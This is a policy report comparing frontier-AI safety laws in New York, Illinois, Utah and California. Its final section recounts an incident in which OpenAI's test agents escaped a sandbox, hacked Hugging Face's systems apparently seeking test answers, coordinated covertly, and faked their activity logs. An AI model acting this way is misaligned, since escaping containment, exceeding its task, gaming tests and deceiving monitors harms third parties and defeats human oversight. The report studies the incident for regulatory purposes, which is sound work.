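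In her approval memo, Hochul complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memo and presents the amendments as her response. Her complaint was fair, because "unreasonable risk" was as hard to apply in this bill as in SB 1047. The amendments solved the problem mostly by removing the standard rather than defining it. California's list of subjects for a framework specifies what a company must write more precisely than how safe its models must be.

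The switch from computing costs to revenue also reduces some companies' duties. A start-up with $300 million in computing costs and $50 million in revenue would have had to meet every requirement in the June bill. Under the amended law, it must publish a basic transparency report and disclose critical safety incidents, but it would not face the attorney general's penalties, which apply only to large developers. City & State New York notes that the earlier test would also have covered foreign companies, such as Chinese developers, that tend to have lower revenue.

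Some changes strengthened the bill. The amended law lowers the threshold for a covered risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations even if the training cost less than $100 million. And it adds a requirement, as in California, that large developers send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

The sponsors treated the compromise as a victory. Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that California's SB 53 was "merely a first step". By contrast, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the law because it largely matched SB 53 and so gave companies clearer expectations. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support.

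### What New York still does differently

New York requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't wait to finish a long internal investigation before reporting. Both states have a 24-hour deadline when people are in imminent danger.

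The shorter deadline applies to fewer events than the sponsors originally wanted. The June bill covered the theft of a model's weights, the failure of important controls and a model acting on its own, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's definition, under which theft of the weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm also counts if it results from a catastrophic risk that materializes, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The cyberattack that Bores thought Anthropic should have had to disclose would probably not qualify.

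New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, while California's limit is $1 million for any violation. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives the $3 million figure in most places but $2 million in one line; the statute sets it at $3 million. Gluck also lists injunctions among the remedies, but the amended section on violations provides only for civil penalties. The attorney general might still seek an injunction under New York's general law against repeated illegal acts in business.

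The most important difference may be a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers submit their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York's office probably could not restore the ban on dangerous releases, because its power to add duties covers reporting and publication.

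Large developers will pay for the office, and the department will set each one's share. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement must name the company's contacts and major owners. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which should be the first official public list of large frontier developers. But the statute does not let the office reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

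New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. City & State New York counts this as a gain for the sponsors, but Gluck thinks the change from "approach" to "handle" may make no practical difference. A company could satisfy either wording with a long description of weak precautions.

New York's act is weaker than SB 53 on whistleblowing because it has no protections of its own. The state's existing general whistleblower law narrows the gap by protecting workers who report suspected violations of law or specific dangers to public safety.

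### The law before January 2027

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment on January 6, 2026, and the second chamber passed it on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed it on March 27. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after she signed it. On a literal reading, the ban on dangerous releases was in force for eight days before the amendment repealed it and moved the act's effective date to January 1, 2027. This was probably harmless, since both chambers had already approved the replacement.

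Developers have no duty to publish frameworks or report incidents to New York until the act takes effect in January 2027. The office has to create an incident reporting system, a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk and a form for the disclosure statements. It did not yet have a name when Davis Polk described the law. Its annual reports are required starting January 1, 2028, so the public may wait a year after the law takes effect for any official account of incidents.

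### The campaign against Bores

Bores was running for Congress in a crowded race while Hochul considered his bill. On November 17, 2025, a month before she signed it, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would oppose him. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had launched that August with more than $100 million in commitments, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

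The Tech Oversight Project, which had campaigned for the RAISE Act, says Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake attacked candidates over issues unrelated to cryptocurrency. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, had worked at Fairshake.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors AI regulation, and an affiliated super PAC supported Bores. Both sides raised this money for races across the country, so the totals do not measure what either spent on Bores's race.

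The campaign shows that sponsoring a frontier bill can bring a state legislator well-funded national opposition when he runs for higher office. It is not enough to determine how many votes he lost over the bill, since voters in a crowded race choose for many reasons and would not learn much about AI policy from advertisements about other subjects. The support he received could also have offset some of the damage.

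Leading the Future's campaign against Bores also cannot explain how New York's legislators voted on the bill, because they passed it five months before the group named him as a target. They approved the amendments after that announcement, but the amendments brought the law closer to what the industry wanted, so voting for them carried much less political risk.

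## Illinois and Utah in 2026: one bill enacted, one defeated

Illinois became the third state with a frontier-model safety law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Democrats control the state's government, as they do in California and New York. Earlier that year, Utah's Republican-controlled legislature considered HB 286, a bill with the same computing threshold and many of the same duties. A Republican wrote the bill, but the Trump administration opposed it, and the full House never voted on it.

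### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 dates from January 2025 and is titled "Business-Tech" in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois legislators often file placeholder bills under such titles and add the substance later. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate adopted all four on May 21 and passed the bill 52 to 5 that day. The House passed it unchanged, 110 to 0, on May 27, and Pritzker signed it on July 6.

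An earlier bill with the same name as SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, also required safety frameworks and incident reports. Unlike SB 315, it included a plan for ILCompute, a public computing resource like California's CalCompute.

Senator Edly-Allen filed all four amendments, according to LegiScan, which does not record who asked her for them. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, one of the groups behind California's SB 53, helped shape the bill, according to a Capitol News Illinois story carried by WTOP. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, criticized the audit requirement in committee on May 20. Edly-Allen filed her last two amendments on May 20 and 21, and the audit requirement stayed in the bill.

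OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, and it still preferred federal rules. But Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team told an Illinois Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators estimated that the three states had about 20 percent of the country's population and 40 percent of its AI market. OpenAI accepted a law with an audit requirement that California's lacked, perhaps because it expected to follow state rules anyway and wanted them to match.

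All five votes against the bill came from Republican senators, but most Republicans who voted supported it. The party's leaders in the two chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, co-sponsored it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) described the law to constituents as a set of standards for leading AI companies.

### What Illinois copied and added

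The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats much of California's SB 53, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents and the ten subjects of a frontier AI framework. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the registration of large developers and the maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones match New York's. As in California and New York, developers have 24 hours to report an incident that puts people in imminent danger.

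The law's threshold for property damage is more than $1 billion, as in California and New York. WTOP misreports it as $1 million, which would cover many ordinary cyberattacks and frauds.

Most of the law's provisions start on January 1, 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini, although WTOP reports that the law takes effect in 2028. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it every year, while New York requires renewal every two years. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028.

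Illinois's law protects whistleblowers more strongly than New York's. SB 315 protects the same safety staff as California's law and also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports that a company has violated SB 315.

Under the law, the state agency can also let developers comply with a federal law instead, but only if that law has equivalent or stricter standards and requires independent audits. Congress could still override the state law outright.

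### The annual audits

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. WTOP reports that New York required a single audit, but the final version of the RAISE Act requires none. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York.

The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but it may ban copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

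The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and sensitive security information.

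Ninia Linero of TechNet complained that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification for auditors. The complaint is partly right. The statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors have no settled standard for checking a frontier developer's safety work. If a promise in a framework is vague, the auditor must also decide what the company meant. OpenAI and the Midas Project had disagreed over this kind of question in their dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex.

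The audit requires less judgment than TechNet implied, because an auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If a framework promises two rounds of biological weapons tests before release, for example, the auditor can check whether the company ran both. Legislators also left almost 18 months between the law's signing and the first audits, which gives audit firms some time to develop methods.

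Wisor saw the opposite weakness, that a company could write a poor framework, follow every step of it and pass its audit with a model that is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outside evaluators to judge the risks of the models themselves and whether the models are ready for release. That would address the larger danger, but it would require far more of the subjective judgment that worries TechNet.

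### Didech's examples of harm

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, argued at the signing that the harms it addressed were not theoretical. He said the first "AI-inspired mass shooting" had already happened and that people had used AI systems to attack a municipal water and drainage utility. He also alluded to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too powerful a cyberweapon to release to the public.

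Didech did not name the shooting or the utility in the remarks WTOP reported, but we can still compare events of these kinds with the statute.

A mass shooting would ordinarily fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, even if a chatbot had encouraged the gunman. The clause on weapons does not cover guns, and the clause on crimes covers only those a model commits without meaningful human oversight. To qualify, the shooting would also have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

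A developer must also report a "loss of control" that causes any death or injury, but the statute does not define "loss of control." Applying the phrase to a chatbot that violated its safety training would stretch it, since the developer could still change the model or switch it off, though a lawyer could argue for that reading. Rules on what chatbots may tell users, like those in California's SB 243, address harm from such a chatbot more directly.

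The attack on the utility is closer to the law's subject, but Illinois kept California's rule that a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Didech spoke of AI systems being "utilized", which suggests that people directed them. The attack would also have to meet the law's threshold for casualties or damage. Under the $1 million threshold that WTOP reported, a damaged pumping station might have been enough. The attack could still matter to a developer's risk assessments, because a model that helps a person break into a utility today may later be able to do more of the work alone.

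Mythos fits the law best, because a large developer's framework has to address dangerous capabilities, stolen weights and internal use. If Anthropic kept a model for its own use, it would have to give the state summaries of any internal risk assessments but would not have to publish a transparency report. If it let selected customers use the model for their own work, that would count as deployment, and Anthropic would have to publish a report. But Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos from the public without an Illinois law requiring it to, and SB 315 would have allowed a public release.

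Mythos is also an example of a dangerous ability, not of a harm that had occurred. It supports Edly-Allen's argument for the law, that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). An earlier frontier bill in the Illinois General Assembly likewise referred to models that "may" threaten the public. SB 315 is an anticipatory law, although Didech was right that AI had already been involved in real harms. Its main definitions come from a California law written before any catastrophe of the kind it covers had occurred, and legislators did not widen them to cover the shooting or the attack on the utility.

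### Utah's HB 286 and its child-protection plan

Representative Doug Fiefia, a former Google sales manager, announced HB 286 on January 19, 2026, the day before Utah's legislative session began. The bill combined an anticipatory law with a harm-driven one. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. If they ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use, they would also have needed a child protection plan.

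Fiefia was also sponsoring a separate bill on chatbots and minors. He told Deseret News (2026) that both bills came from the same concern, that AI was "already shaping kids' lives" while the rules had not caught up. KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children* introduced his proposals with a reference to tragic news stories about AI and young people. Child safety groups and AI experts contributed to HB 286, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

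The January 28 substitute text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) sets a much lower threshold for child safety incidents than for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk must threaten harm on the same scale as in the Illinois bill. A child safety incident occurs if a chatbot behaves in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing the death, injury or severe emotional distress of even one minor. If a large developer's chatbot had urged a 14-year-old to hurt himself, the company might have had to report it within 15 days.

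But the child-protection plan had a large gap, because it applied only to chatbots that large frontier developers ran themselves and that had at least a million monthly users. A small company with a companion app would have had no duties under HB 286, even if the app used another company's frontier model, whereas California's SB 243 covers such a company.

| Subject | Illinois SB 315 | Utah HB 286 |
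|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | At least $500 million |
| Help with a weapon of mass destruction | Only expert-level help counts | Any assistance counts |
| Child protection | None | A plan for popular chatbots |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2028 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
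| Imminent danger to people | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Also reportable if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Utah's HB 286 was weaker than Illinois's law on audits and deadlines, but it would have required companies to report more. They would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if the thief had not yet used them, which Illinois does not require. Officials can do more about a stolen model before someone uses it to hurt people. HB 286 would also have protected employees of frontier developers generally, not just safety staff, from retaliation, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists reinstatement and damages among the remedies.

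### The White House memo and the bill's defeat

A Utah House committee approved HB 286 by 8 votes to 0 on January 27 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). It called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, but did not identify any provision as the problem. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate.

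Michael McKell, the Senate sponsor of HB 286, said the White House had raised national security concerns. He did not explain them when asked, according to KUER (2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had opposed heavy state regulation but exempted child safety from the federal preemption it proposed. The exemption could have protected the child-protection half of the bill, but the administration rejected the whole bill.

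More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on March 3, asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states (Mintz, *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). Writing three days before the end of Utah's session, they argued that state AI laws were consistent with conservative principles.

HB 286 never left the Utah House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it died in the Senate. The action history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, on February 5. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and ended its progress on March 6 by striking the enacting clause, the words that would have made it law.

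Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough "confusion and conflicting opinions" to doom the bill (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). But the House had put the bill on hold a week before the date of the memo, so the memo can't explain the original delay. Legislators may have heard the administration's objections privately or had doubts of their own. The memo more plausibly helped make the temporary hold permanent.

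Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, HB 438, got further than HB 286. The House passed it by 68 to 1 on February 20, eight days after the memo, but the Senate rejected it by 15 to 12 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Broadband Breakfast may have confused the two bills. HB 438's Senate sponsor was Cullimore, the majority leader, who had received the White House memo. The bill failed even though it had his support and lacked the frontier duties, so it is less certain that HB 286 would have passed without federal opposition.

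### Party control and federal opposition

Support for regulation crossed party lines in both states. Most Republican senators in Illinois voted for SB 315, and HB 286 had no opposing votes in its Utah committee. Some conservatives outside the legislatures also accepted the basic approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point.

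White House opposition to state AI laws probably made party control matter more. Illinois' Democratic leaders had little reason to defer to Trump, and Pritzker presented SB 315 as an answer to federal inaction. Utah's Republican leaders risked conflict with a president of their own party. Florida followed a similar pattern that winter. Its Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

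The comparison can't isolate the effect of federal opposition. Illinois' bill had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Utah's included additional duties on child safety. Utah's legislative session was also short, so a delay of a few weeks could defeat a bill.

After the dispute, Fiefia beat Dan McCay, a sitting state senator, in the June 23 Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and by late November he was senator-elect. When announcing HB 286, he had claimed that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it, but that figure should be treated cautiously because it came from the bill's own campaign. Primary voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but his win shows that a Republican could sponsor a frontier bill against the White House's wishes and then easily win a Republican primary.

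## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the gap it showed in California's law

In July 2026, within a week of Governor Pritzker signing Illinois' law, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the three state frontier laws, only California's SB 53 was in force. Legislators had cited loss of control as a reason for passing it, but a state official said the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

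### The break-in and the disclosures that followed

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

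The models were running as agents, meaning they pursued a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), a background paper for an August 10 hearing.

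Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the company had found no evidence of access to its own customers' data, or of broad access to the data of Hugging Face's customers (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). There were no reports of injuries.

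Anthropic then reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organizations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the models had not broken out of the test environment, because someone had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Meta also disclosed incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May case in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these events either.

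### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His view matters because his office receives the reports, but a court could disagree.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first is unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into another company's systems, and nobody has said that an outsider obtained the weights of OpenAI's models.

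The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The agents' conduct matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the known harm at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. It describes the break-in best, and doesn't apply only because nobody was hurt. Requiring death or injury has odd results. If agents escaped and disrupted a hospital's computers, and one patient died, the developer would have to report it. But neither the second nor the third category would cover an escape that caused $900 million in damage to businesses and injured nobody.

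The fourth is the hardest to rule out. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't require an injury. METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like deception aimed at monitoring. The agents' ability to do this while attacking another company is also some evidence of increased catastrophic risk, though lawyers could argue about whether the increase was "material". METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified, so he may not have known about the logs.

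The fourth category has an exception for deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception applies only to that category, and "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. It would therefore cover a test that invited models to trick their supervisors. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception arguably would not cover uninvited deception during that test. KQED read the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

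SB 53 can cover an incident even if the model is unreleased. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires each report to say whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so legislators expected some reports about models that the public could not yet use. The main obstacle to covering the Hugging Face break-in was the law's requirement of injury or very large damage.

Officials have sometimes described these rules inaccurately. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said at the hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes" because a loss of control had to threaten 50 people or a billion dollars. She had combined two categories, and a loss of control that injures one person is in fact reportable. Her criticism that the law has gaps is still sound, because a serious cyberattack could injure nobody and cause far less than a billion dollars in damage.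 The hearing's background paper also left out the deception category.

Legislators created most of this gap deliberately. Bauer-Kahan's committee recorded in September 2025 that they had limited "certain categories" of incidents to those that result in harm, as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. San Francisco Public Press reported that month that lawmakers had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result to Mission Local, saying the law wasn't meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That defense is reasonable for a stolen laptop or a criminal who breaks into a company's email, but it is weaker when the attacker is the developer's own model.

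### The same facts under four frontier bills

The table shows whether the July break-in would likely count as an incident under each bill's definition. It includes two versions of New York's RAISE Act because the March 2026 amendments changed the likely result.

| Bill | Closest wording | Would the break-in have been reportable? | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, final text of 2024 | A model acts on its own, other than at a user's request, and demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably, but it is uncertain whether the break-in increased the risk | 72 hours | No, vetoed |
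| California SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not as a loss of control; uncertain as deception | 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | A model acts on its own, or important controls fail, and the event shows an increased risk of critical harm | Probably | 72 hours | No, amended in March 2026 |
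| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | No, most provisions start in January 2027 |

It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were acting at a user's request, since its staff had asked them to hack, but that argument is weak because nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The company could also have argued that the break-in revealed an existing risk without increasing it. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act avoided this problem by covering events that showed an increased risk.

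All the answers assume that at least one of the models was large enough to count as a frontier model. OpenAI's most advanced models probably are, but companies seldom publish their computing figures. SB 1047 also set a threshold of more than $100 million in computing costs, which an unreleased prototype might not have reached. One of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model, according to Guru, who asked whether lawmakers should lower the threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to.

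New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap. Their shorter deadlines will not help if an event is not reportable. New York can partly fix this without a new law, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements. Utah's failed HB 286 fit the break-in more closely than any of the enacted laws, because a loss of control could be reportable under it even if nobody was hurt.

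### Would SB 1047 have served better?

Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He had been less critical in July, when he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work wasn't finished. He was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in showing that his vetoed bill was right, so his claim needs checking against the bill's text.

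He is probably right about reporting, but a report would have added little in this case. OpenAI announced its role five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. Under a 72-hour deadline, the attorney general would have learned of it a few days earlier at most.

The better argument is that if OpenAI had reported in May that agents had hijacked a German website, the state could have asked about the test environment before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity that month, but the public did not learn about the hijacking until September. The argument assumes that OpenAI understood what it was seeing, but the company says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

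It is harder to argue that SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Its ban on using dangerous models had an exception for evaluation, and the break-in happened during an evaluation. The bill also required a shutdown switch, but OpenAI could not have used it in time if it did not know that the agents had escaped.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 1047, argued that California could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to take more precautions. The bill's annual audits might have revealed that OpenAI was testing dangerous models with too little monitoring. But they could easily have missed the flaw that let the agents out, which nobody knew about.

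SB 1047 would have made the most difference after the break-in. If OpenAI had violated it, the attorney general could have used a law written for frontier developers to ask a court to impose penalties and order safer testing.

Governor Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". She did not concede that the veto was a mistake. But the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations cover only which models and developers the law applies to, so the legislature would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

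Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still preferred federal regulation and called for an institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the incident.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53

On August 21, a month after announcing the incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

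OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, so news reports called this a reversal. The change was smaller than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI had already supported Illinois' law, which requires audits, before the break-in.

OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, which Constantin quotes as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The break-in at Hugging Face would qualify, but a hijacked website might not if it held nothing confidential. Agents that attacked OpenAI's own systems or turned off its monitoring would not qualify, because no third party would be involved. Yet an attack on a developer's own monitoring may be the earliest sign of a more dangerous loss of control.

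Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, raises the question of why OpenAI wants more regulation. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had taken "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. If the law required similar measures from everyone, its competitors would face the same work and delays, which one expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez could help OpenAI keep its lead. This concern is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to reject monitoring, because a small company whose agents escape can do as much damage to an outsider as a large one. Legislators could address the concern by basing each company's duties on the capabilities of the models it tests.

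The timing limited what the request could achieve, because California's legislative session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's post (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026). In their November report, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California needed to ensure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

### The legislators' appeal to the companies

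On September 4, Wiener, Bores and Didech, who had sponsored the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, published an open letter to the leading AI companies. They called the July incident "a warning shot" and asked the companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing framework, an agreement on the speed of development that independent third parties would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their statement that the framework would not replace government action.

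The three had little confidence that their own legislatures would act quickly. They wrote in the letter that AI was likely to advance faster than governments were acting, so they asked the companies for a voluntary pact. A pact could take effect long before a new statute, but a company could leave when the agreement became expensive, which is the weakness SB 53 was supposed to correct. Wiener did not ask for a complete pause, partly because anyone can already download many capable models.

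### SB 813 and AB 1405

Newsom signed two AI auditing bills on September 9. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate independent verification organizations, which are auditors with the expertise to evaluate risks from AI systems. The agency must write the criteria for these organizations by January 1, 2028. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess.

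Both bills date from February 2025, about 17 months before the break-in, so they were not written in response to it. There is no clear evidence that the break-in changed the text of either one. The bills address the industry's earlier objection that AI auditing lacked standards and qualified firms. They do not appear to change SB 53's definition of an incident.

The break-in may still have helped the bills pass. The legislature held its hearing on August 10 and ended its session three weeks later, with AI safety in the news throughout. But the hearing is imperfect evidence, because Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who led it, said it was scheduled before the story broke. Newsom signed three weeks before his deadline, but that may not reflect urgency, since he signed several child-safety bills the next day.

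In February, Wiener predicted that audit requirements might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The September laws are a step toward that, because a future legislature that wanted to require audits could rely on auditors the state had already approved.

The investigation of the break-in shows why the terms of an audit matter. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, needed OpenAI's permission to examine the agents' behavior. They looked at 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could therefore report much more about the agents than about the company. An auditor with legal rights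 of access would not have had to accept those limits.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that such tests were strictly controlled. Bonta calls the agents' attack "entirely foreseeable".

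The suit makes two claims, neither under SB 53. The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures and allowed its agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

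Unlike SB 53, these older laws do not require 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework. A promise that a test environment is secure might not qualify as either, while the Unfair Competition Law covers any misleading business practice. SB 53 could still have supported a claim if OpenAI broke a commitment in its published framework. The complaint alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies, but the state would have had to prove that those policies were part of the framework.

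The nuisance claim may be harder to win. OpenAI can argue that its agents entered the systems of a few organizations, not those of the general public. The state can answer that almost any internet-connected computer could be the next target. A judge would have to decide whether such a widespread risk is enough to support the claim when only a few victims have been harmed so far.

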